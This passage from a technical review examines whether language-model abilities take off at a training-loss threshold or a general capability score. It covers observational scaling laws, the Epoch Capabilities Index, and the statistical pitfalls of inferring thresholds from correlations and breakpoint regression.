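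Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, studied models whose layers contain many sub-networks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. All the models in the main experiment were trained on the same 125 billion tokens. Adding experts kept lowering the training loss. As it fell, scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag rose, while scores on GSM8K rose up to a point and then sometimes fell. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts per token reasoned better. Taking the most common of 128 answers and training further with reinforcement learning both raised GSM8K scores, but neither removed the pattern. The team suggests that with more experts, each one learns from less text, which hurts reasoning more than memory. A larger training set might therefore shift the point at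 which scores start to fall.

*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found a similar split in models that run the same layers several times. These models did better on reasoning tasks than ordinary models with equal perplexity, while scores on memory tasks followed perplexity closely.

The training method can also have a large effect. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the training procedure so that different batches of text would pull the model's parameters in more similar directions. They trained two 3-billion-parameter models on the same data, one with the change and one without.

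| | Standard training | Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K | 44.0% | 59.0% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 32.0% | 40.0% |
| MMLU | 47.8% | 48.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 32.8% | 29.6% |

A difference of 0.004 in loss can hardly account for 15 points on GSM8K. The effect was much smaller in a pair of 1-billion-parameter models, where GSM8K rose from 18% to 20% at identical loss. MMLU scores barely changed in either pair, although they had taken off at the same loss as GSM8K in Du and colleagues' experiment.

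MMLU scores don't always follow training loss so closely. *GLM-4.5* (2025) comes from the same two institutions as the loss-threshold study, Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University. It reports that adding attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier tokens, did not improve a model's training loss but consistently raised its scores on MMLU and another reasoning benchmark. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on the test tasks.

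Most of these studies compare scores at the end of training and don't record the loss at which each model rose above chance. Two models could take off at the same loss and then improve at different rates. But if a model's design and training method affect the rest of the curve, they may well affect the starting point too. Du and colleagues listed both as factors they hadn't tested.

Their claim also covers only models that answer from a prompt, without fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models with different amounts of weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero, and then fine-tuned them on particular tasks. In some cases, models with more weight decay had a worse pre-training loss but performed better after fine-tuning.

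### When loss and scores move in opposite directions

Under the loss-based definition, a score should keep rising as the loss falls past the threshold. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) describes an exception in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model should prefer "Mary". Between training steps 1,000 and 5,000, the model's loss on a fixed sample of text fell steadily from 3.73 to 2.80, but its accuracy on the task dropped below chance and then recovered.

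Scores can also rise while loss gets worse. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) reports this for conventional language models that had begun to overfit, meaning their loss on text outside the training set was rising. The models assigned lower probabilities to both the right and wrong options, but the gap between them kept widening, so multiple-choice scores kept improving. This is less of a worry for the 2.2 result, since 93.4% of the documents in that training collection appeared only once.

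Even where a loss threshold exists, it may not be the earliest sign of a new ability. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) studied the ability to continue a repeated random sequence in five Pythia training runs. It compared the best loss threshold chosen in hindsight with a measurement of the internal component that the ability builds on. The internal measurement gave the earlier signal in four of the five runs. The smallest model later lost part of the mechanism, so passing a threshold doesn't guarantee that a model keeps the ability.

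## Does a general capability score show when a task will take off?

Unlike a loss threshold, an overall score isn't tied to one collection of text, so if it showed where performance on a task rises above chance, researchers could compare take-off points across companies and model designs. Overall scores do show roughly where tasks take off, and they do so better than model size or training compute. They are much less useful for showing whether a take-off is abrupt.

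### Why one number can stand for many tests

A single capability score only makes sense if models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, checked this by applying methods from research on human intelligence to scores on 12 tests from a public leaderboard. After removing near-copies of the same model, they had 591 models and found consistent positive correlations between the tests. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, gives the average correlation between these tests as 0.73. The average between cognitive tests taken by people is about 0.45 to 0.50.

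Ilić and Gignac concluded that the models share a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the variation across tests. They also found a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. They left open whether the general factor reflects something like intelligence or just accumulated learning, but the distinction doesn't matter for predicting a task score.

Principal component analysis is a common way to compute a general capability score. It takes a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, called the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. If three models scored 30, 50 and 70 on one test and 40, 60 and 80 on another, the first component would capture all the variation, because either score could be worked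 out from the other. Real scores don't match this exactly, so the first component captures only part of the variation.

### Predicting one task from eight benchmarks

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used components to study tasks that were thought to jump. They collected scores for 77 base models (models that had only been pre-trained) from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, maths, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English.

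The first component, a weighted average of all eight benchmarks, captured nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together captured about 97%. The second gave most weight to maths and code, and the third to programming.

Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of training compute (R² above 0.9), but the same amount of compute produced more ability in some families than in others. This is why a graph of task scores against compute looks so scattered when it mixes models from several developers.

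Finally, Ruan and colleagues linked the components to the score on a new task with a logistic curve:

task score ≈ h / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's values on the three components. The team fitted the weights β and the constant α separately for each task, while h, which sets the top of the curve, came out at 1 in most cases. Each task's prediction therefore uses its own weighting of the three values rather than one general score, although the first value contains most of the information.

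They tried this on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words, and answering questions in Persian. None of these tasks was among the eight benchmarks, so a jump in a task's score couldn't raise the general score meant to predict it.

To test the predictions, the team fitted the curves to weaker models and checked them on stronger ones. It split the models at the training compute of Llama 2 7B (8.4 × 10²² operations, about a quarter of what OpenAI used for its largest GPT-3), which put 47 in the weaker group and 30 in the stronger. This split made the test too easy for the two arithmetic tasks, because many models below the dividing line were already nearly perfect at them. For those tasks, the team lowered the line to a quarter of that compute and removed GSM8K, which consists of maths word problems,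 from the eight benchmarks.

On all four tasks, scores followed smooth S-shaped curves, and the curves fitted to weaker models predicted the stronger ones well. Their mean squared error on the held-out models was much lower than that of predictions from training compute or model size. The team published its fitted curves in May 2024, and the predictions held up when it checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is good evidence that the method was not tuned to the test set. However, the models used for fitting included some that scored slightly above chance, which makes prediction easier than if they had all scored at chance.

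The same method worked beyond question-answering. It predicted GPT-4's overall score on two benchmarks for AI agents from much weaker models, and programming ability contributed heavily to that prediction. It also predicted how much strong models would gain on GSM8K from chain-of-thought prompting, which Wei and colleagues had listed as a technique that helps only above a certain scale.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) later made a similar comparison with far more models, using the scores of 4,395 leaderboard models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of difficult BIG-Bench tasks. Kearns left out each subtask in turn, computed components from the other 18, fitted the relation on the lowest 80% of scores and predicted the top 20%. The components predicted scores better than model size did on all 19 subtasks. The average squared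 error was 1.47 with components and 3.56 with size, on a transformed scale that makes the figures useful mainly for comparison. Size was probably bound to predict poorly, since many models on the leaderboard must have been about equally large.

The average also hides large differences between subtasks. The error from components was 0.09 for questions about a table of penguins and 10.1 for working out when someone could have done something. A general summary of ability can therefore predict scores closely on one kind of short written reasoning puzzle and badly on another.

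### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of scores, which is hard to get for models released years apart. New models are rarely run on old tests, and early models score zero on the tests of 2026. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that works with many scores missing, and Epoch AI's index uses it.

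The method gives every model an ability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − D))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how fast the score rises with ability near that point. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the known scores.

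A general capability score can compare models that took different tests, as long as the tests have some models in common. Suppose models A and B took an easy test, and models B and C took a hard one. B's two scores show how much harder the second test is, so A and C can be put on one scale even though they have no test in common. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of what they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark.

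The scale is arbitrary, because the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, the index fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. The page also compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but very different slopes: ARC-AGI, which consists of visual pattern puzzles, and WeirdML, which consists of unusual machine-learning problems that a model has to solve by writing code.

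| | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) | WeirdML (slope 0.08) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at index 140 | 25% | 39% |
| Expected score at index 145 | 48% | 49% |
| Expected score at index 150 | 72% | 59% |
| Index points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 13 | about 35 |

ARC-AGI scores rise from 20% to 80% over about two-thirds of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 in general capability score. On WeirdML, the same rise takes nearly twice that distance. Someone who looked only at the ARC-AGI curve might well call the rise a jump.

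A steep slope doesn't necessarily mean that an ability arrives suddenly. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a measure of how widely a benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If the questions are all about equally hard, a model that can answer one can soon answer most of them, and the score rises quickly. If they range from easy to very hard, the score climbs slowly. A test-writer can therefore produce a steep curve by choosing questions of similar difficulty. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this choice as a trade-off. A thousand questions of similar difficulty distinguish finely between models within a narrow range of ability, while a thousand of mixed difficulty cover a wide range less precisely.

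Tasks seem to take off in a sensible order as the index rises. The next table gives scores from Epoch AI's 2025 data on three maths benchmarks: GSM8K, a mock AIME (an American competition for strong school students), and FrontierMath, whose problems go up to research level. The index values have probably shifted a little since then, because Epoch AI refits the whole index whenever it adds data.

| Model | Index | GSM8K | Mock AIME | FrontierMath (tiers 1–3) |
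|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 95 | 7% | | |
| Mistral 7B | 112 | 54% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126 | 92% | 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130 | | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136 | | 38% | 6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 140 | | 77% | 11% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150 | | 87% | 25% |

The original GPT-4 solved nearly all school word problems but almost none of the mock AIME problems. Most of the later rise in AIME scores came as general capability scores went from 130 to 140. At 140, FrontierMath scores were only starting to rise.

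Individual models can be far from the curve. At an index of about 138.6, one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73% on the mock AIME, while Claude Opus 4.1, without its extended reasoning mode, scored 40%. All three benchmarks are also used to calculate the index, so it partly reflects the scores it is compared with.

Scores on the flat ends of the curve give much less information about a model's index than scores in the middle. *A benchmark is a sensor* estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would determine a model's index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4. Scores close to zero are similarly imprecise. Ho and colleagues suspect that they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because most models were still on the flat part of the curve. The index is therefore least reliable for locating the take-off points of tasks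 that almost no model can do yet.

### A smooth curve that looks like a threshold

The index formula starts from zero. For multiple-choice tests, Kearns borrows a version from the theory of educational testing that starts from chance level instead. Take an invented four-option task and let x be a model's overall accuracy, from 0 to 1. Suppose that

task score = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−20(x − 0.6))

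The 0.25 is chance level, 0.6 is the difficulty and 20 is the slope. At x = 0.5, for example, the exponent is −20 × (−0.1) = 2 and e² is about 7.39, so the score is 0.25 + 0.75/(1 + 7.39), or about 0.34.

| Overall accuracy x | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

The task score barely moves as the general capability score rises from 0.3 to 0.4, but it climbs from a little above chance to 91% between 0.5 and 0.7. On a graph with one point per model, most people would draw a threshold at about 0.5.

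Yet the formula has no special point at 0.5. The score's margin above chance grows about sevenfold with each 0.1 increase in x, from about 0.2 percentage points at x = 0.3 to 1.3 points at 0.4 and 8.9 points at 0.5. The first increase is too small to see, so the rise becomes obvious only with the second. Growth must then slow as the score approaches 100%.

As with MMLU and C-Eval, the take-off also becomes visible earlier on a longer test. With 250 questions, a guessing model's score has a standard error of about 2.7 points. If take-off means scoring at least two standard errors above chance, this task takes off at x = 0.47. With 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.4 points, and the same task takes off at x = 0.38.

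Although a smooth formula can therefore produce what looks like a threshold, real thresholds may still exist. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that stays at exactly zero up to some ability, rises in a straight line and then stays at 100%. This curve has a true threshold at the corner where the rise begins. It fitted the benchmark data about as well as the logistic curve (R² of 0.868 against 0.864), so benchmark averages evidently can't show whether scores start to rise at a definite point or increase gradually from the beginning. The two curves differ most near the corners, where models' scores differ least and noise matters most.

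### Does the steepness mean anything?

One objection carries over from GPT-3's addition scores: how steep a rise looks depends on the scale of the horizontal axis. A change of scale can even remove a threshold altogether. In the worked example, suppose that somebody reports overall performance as

y = 1 / (1 + e^−20(x − 0.6))

instead of x. The six models now have overall scores of 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.50, 0.88 and 0.98. They are in the same order as before, and y is as good a ranking as x. But the task score is now 0.25 + 0.75y, a straight line, and the threshold has vanished.

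Average accuracy is no more the true scale than y is, even though y may seem an unlikely choice because it was built from the task itself. The average depends on which benchmarks are included, and scores cluster near the top once models get almost everything right on the easy ones.

Epoch AI's index is more principled, but its units depend on an assumption. Epoch AI says the scale is linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds only if every benchmark has the same S-shape apart from its position and slope. The fitting procedure spaces out the models so that their scores fit logistic curves as closely as possible, so it is not very surprising that scores plotted against the index look smooth and logistic, and this may not be a discovery about the models.

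The circularity is only partial, because all the benchmarks share one axis and the procedure can't stretch it to suit each of them separately. If one benchmark jumped while twenty others changed gradually over the same range, stretching the axis to smooth out the jump would worsen the fit of the other twenty, so the jump would still show up as a steep slope or a bad fit.

Some comparisons between tasks don't depend on the index's units. At an index of 145.4, ARC-AGI's curve rises by about 5.3 percentage points per index point and WeirdML's by 2. Stretching the axis there would shrink both numbers by the same factor, so ARC-AGI would still rise about 2.6 times as fast. A change of units also wouldn't affect the order in which tasks pass a given score, such as 50%. But the index alone can't show whether the mock AIME rises faster than GSM8K, because the two take off in different regions of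 the index, and a change of units could stretch one region and squeeze the other.

Another option is to convert the index into units with a concrete meaning. Ruan and colleagues converted a model's ability into the training compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it. For Epoch AI's index, a natural choice is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes people. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, the 13-point gain that takes ARC-AGI from 20% to 80% corresponds to a sixfold increase in the time horizon. Whether that is sudden is still a matter of judgement, but it can be judged in terms of task length instead of index points.

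### Is one number enough?

The other main objection is that models have several abilities rather than one, so a task would take off at a different point in each kind of model. Kearns offers the most direct evidence that general scores partly reflect something simpler than ability. The average correlation between pairs of the 19 BIG-Bench Hard subtasks was 0.64. Correlations ranged from 0.93 between two tasks that involve looking up the properties of listed objects to 0.11 between judging statements about sport and working out who is lying.

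Kearns then fitted a logistic curve for each subtask to predict its score from the number of parameters, and correlated the residuals. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48, so subtask scores rise and fall together partly because larger models do better at most things. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in such data is largely a stand-in for model size.

That seems to go a little too far. Three-quarters of the average correlation remained after the adjustment, and 0.48 is about what researchers find between cognitive tests in people. Parameter count is also a crude control, since it leaves out how much text a model was trained on and how good the text was. Those differences could account for some of the remaining correlation, but a general score is supposed to reflect them. A score that stood in for both size and training quality would still be good enough for locating a take-off.

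It is also hard to say how dominant the largest factor is. In Kearns's simplest analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the subtasks shared. In Kearns's preferred model, which transforms the scores to allow for S-shaped curves and adjusts for size, the two largest factors accounted for 41% and 36%. The transformation alone gave nearly the same split (41% and 37%), so the size adjustment can't explain why the first factor became less dominant. In Zhu's data, a similar transformation made the first factor more dominant. The number of factors also varies. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight.

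Zhu analysed newer models, using a July 2026 snapshot of Artificial Analysis' leaderboard. Across 96 model configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the first component captured 79.4% of the variance, and the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79. The first component's share was almost the same as in Ruan and colleagues' data, although the models and most of the benchmarks were different. This suggests that the strong common dimension is not specific to the models of 2023.

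Zhu also tested how much accuracy is lost by predicting scores from one number instead of several. For each of four benchmarks of professional work and tool use, he predicted a model's score from the other eleven benchmarks. The average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance in the scores, and three factors explained 81%. When he used a statistical model based on decision trees instead, the average did better than the three factors. On these figures, the loss from using one number is small and may be zero.

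Even if a general score explains 77% of the variance, it can be several index points off in predicting where scores on a particular task start to rise. In a group that includes both weak and strong models, it can explain most of the variance just by separating the two. An error of several points matters a lot on a curve as steep as the mock AIME's.

The errors are likely to be largest where developers have concentrated on some abilities and neglected others. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their general score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing software, and worse on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern.

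The balance between abilities can also shift over time. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on the general index, METR's time horizon and an index built only from maths benchmarks, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On those three measures, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models. A fourth measure, an index built from WeirdML results, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

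Epoch AI points out that the three measures that sped up focus heavily on maths and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. If progress in such subjects raises the general index faster than other abilities improve, tasks outside them will take off at a higher index score than we would expect from older models.

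## What does a change in correlation show about a threshold?

Another way to look for a threshold is to compare correlations in different groups of models. Suppose a task score is uncorrelated with the overall score among weak models but closely correlated with it among strong ones. This suggests that the task has a threshold somewhere in between, because a task score can depend on general ability only once it rises above chance.

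Both a task with a real threshold and a task whose score rises smoothly would show this pattern. Sometimes it appears only because one group of models is more varied than the other.

A correlation is a number from −1 to 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely the points on a graph follow a straight line. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so it measures only how consistently one score rises with the other. Any curve that always rises has a Spearman correlation of 1, whatever its shape.

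Psychologists have argued for decades about the reverse of this problem. According to one hypothesis, creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, and above that the two are unrelated. Researchers studying either problem use the same statistical methods and make most of the same mistakes.

### Three ways to look for a change

The simplest method is to pick a cut, such as an overall score of 50, and compute the correlation separately on each side. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (Weiss, Steger and colleagues, 2020) lists its weaknesses. The cut needs a justification that doesn't come from the same data. Splitting the sample treats people just above and just below the cut as different in kind. One group is also usually smaller than the other, which makes its correlation less reliable, or less varied, which lowers its correlation. In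 the paper's own two datasets, only 47 of 456 people and 43 of 438 scored above the usual cut.

Sliding windows avoid splitting the models at a single score. The researcher sorts the models by overall score, computes the correlation among, say, the weakest 500, then moves up 200 places and repeats. Another version uses every model each time but gives more weight to those near the score being examined. Both versions blur a sudden change because, near a threshold, they mix models from both sides.

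Narrowing the window also lowers the correlations between benchmarks. The models in a narrow window all have nearly the same overall score, so a model that does better on one benchmark must do worse on others. If there were only two benchmarks and every model in the window had the same total, the correlation between the benchmarks would be exactly −1.

Breakpoint regression, also called segmented regression, estimates the position of the threshold from the data. It fits two straight lines that meet at a point. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, give the equation:

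expected task score = β₀ + β₁z + β₂(z − ψ) × I(z > ψ)

Here z is the overall score, ψ is the breakpoint, and I is 1 above the breakpoint and 0 below it. The slope is β₁ below the breakpoint and β₁ + β₂ above it. With β₀ = 25, β₁ = 0, β₂ = 2 and ψ = 50, a model with an overall score of 40 should get 25% on the task, and a model with an overall score of 60 should get 25 + 2 × 10 = 45%. A computer tries many values of ψ, picks the one that fits the data best, and tests whether β₂ differs from zero.

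This method has the advantage of measuring slopes directly, but it assumes that the data points are independent and scatter equally around the line everywhere. It also assumes that the data follow either one straight line or two. Two lines will fit any bend better than one, so with enough data a smooth curve will produce a significant breakpoint. Sorjonen and colleagues suggest also fitting a smooth curve and comparing the fits. When Ho and colleagues made a similar comparison on benchmark averages, the two kinds of curve fitted almost equally well.

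A breakpoint can even appear when the two abilities are unrelated. Sorjonen and colleagues simulated people with a true IQ and a true creativity score, then multiplied both by a "disturbance", such as illness or lack of effort, that was severe for a few people and mild for most. In one example with 400 simulated people, the true scores were uncorrelated (−0.04), but the observed scores had a significant breakpoint at an IQ of 120, with a correlation of 0.32 below it and −0.09 above. Without the disturbance, the procedure for finding breakpoints found false thresholds less than 5% of the time, so it works when its assumptions hold. Disturbances can also affect language models, as when a badly formatted prompt lowers a model's scores on every test at once.

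Weiss and colleagues found no threshold in either of their datasets with any of their methods. Earlier studies that reported one placed it at IQs ranging from 85 to 120. A larger and more recent study, *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential*, reports one at 102. After half a century, psychologists still disagree about whether the threshold exists, which suggests that it is hard to establish one this way.

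### Choosing the cut after seeing the data

A result is usually called significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. That calculation assumes a single test. If a researcher tries thirty cuts and reports the best one, chance alone will produce a result that looks significant more than 5% of the time.

Medical statisticians have calculated the size of this effect. *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints* (Altman, 1998) discusses cancer studies that divided patients at the tumour-marker level that best separated short from long survival. Choosing the cutpoint this way raises the false-positive rate from 5% to around 40%. After correcting for that choice, a reported p-value of 0.002 becomes about 0.05.

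*TMEM164 mRNA in Adult Glioblastoma* shows the effect in a single dataset. The best cutoff divided 104 brain tumours into two groups whose survival seemed to differ clearly (p = 0.0041). Correcting for the search for that cutoff raised the p-value to 0.094. In another group of patients, the best cutoff gave a survival difference in the opposite direction.

Altman's 40% applies to comparisons of survival, and the figure for correlations would depend on the number of models and cuts. But benchmark researchers can choose the task and the overall score as well as the cut. A researcher who looks through 200 tasks for the clearest change in correlation will find an impressive one even if no task has a threshold.

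Two good remedies are to fix the cut in advance, using other models, or to correct for the search. For breakpoint regression, Weiss and colleagues made this correction with the Davies test, which tests whether the slope changes anywhere in the range. For other methods, a researcher can simulate data without a threshold, run the same search on them many times and count how often it finds a change as large as the one in the real data.

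### A smooth curve gives the same pattern

Even a cut chosen in advance doesn't solve the main problem, which is that a correlation depends on more than the slope. If a task score rises in a straight line with the overall score, then

r = bs / √(b²s² + e²)

where b is the slope, s is the spread (standard deviation) of the overall scores in the group, and e is the spread of the noise in the task score. A threshold is a change in b, but r also changes with s and e.

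A logistic curve's slope changes gradually, and that is enough to produce the whole pattern. The next table gives the expected correlation between task score and overall accuracy in five groups of models. It uses the curve from the previous section's worked example, a four-option task whose score rises fastest at an overall accuracy of 0.6. It assumes that each group's models are spread evenly over its range and that the overall accuracy contains no error.

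| Overall accuracy of the models | Correlation, 200-question test | Correlation, 10,000-question test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30–0.40 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| 0.40–0.50 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
| 0.55–0.65 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 0.82 | 0.97 |
| 0.80–0.90 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

The curve has no threshold, but the first and third rows look like strong evidence for one. With 200 questions, the correlation goes from almost zero to almost perfect. With ten models in each group, the difference would be highly significant (p ≈ 0.001).

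Noise explains the change in correlation. For models with overall scores between 0.30 and 0.40, true task scores range only from 25.2% to 26.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. On a 200-question test, luck alone gives a standard deviation of about 3.1 points, which hides these differences. For models with overall scores between 0.55 and 0.65, true task scores range from 45% to 80%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points, while the noise is hardly any larger.

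The right-hand column suggests that a longer test can distinguish a smooth rise from a real threshold. If the task score is flat up to a certain point, the correlation below that point is zero however long the test is. If the score is rising too slowly to notice, a longer test will raise the correlation, as in the weakest group, where 10,000 questions bring it from 0.10 to 0.58.

Adding more models can also help, but a correlation of 0.10 needs nearly 400 models to be significantly different from zero. Kearns had thousands of models and could detect a correlation of 0.11. With twenty or thirty models, a correlation near zero among weak models is no evidence that the task score is flat.

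The bottom of the table shows a ceiling effect. As scores approach 100%, the real differences between models shrink again and the correlation drops. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a real case in which every model scored between 90% and 95% on one part of a benchmark, and the correlations with other benchmarks were low. So a task can seem to lose its connection with general ability only because it has become too easy.

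The correlation between task score and overall score can change even if the slope doesn't, because correlations are weaker among models with a narrow range of overall scores. This effect is called range restriction. Suppose the task score rises by one point for every point of overall score, at every level, with noise that has a standard deviation of 3 points. Among weak models whose overall scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation is 1/√10, or 0.32. Among strong models whose overall scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, it is 6/√45, or 0.89.

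Benchmarks often differ in the range of models they cover. Epoch AI points out that its METR time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Models so far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. The Fiction.liveBench benchmark covers only models released since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other tests.

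### The correlations in the loss-threshold study

Du and colleagues reported that scores on four datasets begin to rise sharply when training loss falls to about 2.2. They also calculated the correlation between loss and score on each of their twelve datasets. The correlations are negative because lower loss is better.

| Dataset | Shape reported | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | rises from the start | −0.994 | −0.996 |
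| HellaSwag | rises from the start | −0.994 | −0.996 |
| RACE | rises from the start | −0.963 | −0.977 |
| WinoGrande | rises from the start | −0.988 | −0.978 |
| NLPCC-KBQA | rises from the start | −0.982 | −0.984 |
| ClozeT | rises from the start | −0.985 | −0.986 |
| C3 | rises from the start | −0.993 | −0.988 |
| CLUEWSC | rises from the start | −0.972 | −0.947 |
| MMLU | flat, then rises | −0.903 | −0.804 |
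| C-Eval | flat, then rises | −0.884 | −0.831 |
| GSM8K | flat, then rises | −0.874 | −0.975 |
| GSM8K-Chinese | flat, then rises | −0.829 | −0.948 |

They take the weaker correlations on the last four datasets as confirmation that these abilities emerge. The Pearson values range from −0.83 to −0.90 for those four and from −0.96 to −0.99 for the rest. But a Pearson correlation weakens whenever the points follow a curve instead of a straight line, whether or not the curve has a flat part.

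The Pearson values are weak evidence of a threshold, as two hypothetical curves show. Both curves assume checkpoints spread evenly over a range of loss. If the score is flat for the first half of the range and then rises in a straight line, the Pearson correlation has a magnitude of 0.89. If the score instead rises with the fourth power of the drop in loss, with no flat part, the magnitude is 0.87. Both values are typical of the four late datasets.

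The Spearman values should be more useful, because scores on a flat stretch would be in random order. MMLU and C-Eval do have lower values than the other datasets, but GSM8K's −0.975 is almost the same as RACE's −0.977, and GSM8K-Chinese matches CLUEWSC.

If a fraction f of the checkpoints is on a flat stretch in random order and the rest are in perfect order, the Spearman correlation is about 1 − f³ in size. The flat stretch could therefore include at most roughly 58% of the checkpoints for MMLU, but only 29% for GSM8K, or 37% if all the flat scores are exactly equal. Both tests used the same checkpoints, so the flat stretches should be equally long if scores on both tasks began to rise at the same loss. GSM8K scores were probably already rising slowly before the increase became obvious on the graph, which would fit a smooth curve better than an abrupt change at a loss of 2.2.

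Each value in the table covers the whole range of loss. Testing for a change in correlation would require separate values for the checkpoints above and below a loss of 2.2, which Du and colleagues don't give. The data points also come from only three training runs. Each of the up to about 200 checkpoints is nearly the same model as the one before it, so they provide far less evidence than 200 separate models would.

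### Do abilities become more closely related in larger models?

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) claim in *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* that different abilities correlate more strongly in larger models. They call this a "Matthew effect", after the idea that those who have much receive more, and suggest that it may help to explain emergent abilities.

GPT-4-Turbo rewrote benchmark questions in ways meant to test three abilities. Rewording the question or the answer options tested language understanding, adding irrelevant details tested problem solving, and adding another plausible wrong option tested domain knowledge. The three scores were closely correlated across models, with correlations of 0.986 to 0.994.

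Those correlations seem to rest on twelve data points, from six models on two sets of questions. One set was much easier, so every model scored higher on it in all three abilities, and pooling the two sets makes the correlations look stronger. The three scores also come from variations on the same questions, so we should expect them to be closely related.

For the Matthew effect, Zhu and colleagues divided eight models into three groups:

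- small: Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters
- medium: Yi-34B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters
- large: Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo

They report stronger correlations in the groups with larger models, but don't explain what they correlated within a group. They may have pooled several sets of questions or compared answers question by question, and the result would mean something different in each case. The correlation for the two small models can't come from their scores on one set of questions alone, because two points always lie on a straight line and give a correlation of exactly 1 or −1 (unless the two models tie).

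The published scores allow a check on the other two groups. On the rewritten MMLU questions, the correlation between language understanding and domain knowledge is 0.91 for the three medium models and almost exactly 1 for the three large ones. But GPT-4-Turbo was far ahead of the other two large models, so language scores in that group span nearly 16 points, compared with 7 in the medium group. A narrower range of scores tends to lower a correlation, an effect called range restriction. This can account for a difference like that, and with only three models per group, little of the difference needs another explanation.

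Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found the opposite trend after the first models, with correlations falling in later ones. He grouped models by release date and averaged the correlations between four benchmarks of knowledge, maths and programming. The average was 0.90 for eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 0.73 for seven from the next six months, and 0.43 for four released after that. He attributes the last drop to models that specialise in reasoning, but warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions. By then, models were also scoring near the maximum on some of these benchmarks, which would lower the correlations.

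The best evidence comes from *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026), which uses a much larger sample. It sorted 4,576 models from a public leaderboard by their average score on six benchmarks and moved a window of 500 models up the list. For each window, it computed an "effective dimensionality", which is 1 if all six benchmarks rank the models the same way and 6 if the benchmarks are unrelated. This was 2.65 among the weakest models, fell to 1.40 in the upper middle, and rose to 2.52 among the strongest.

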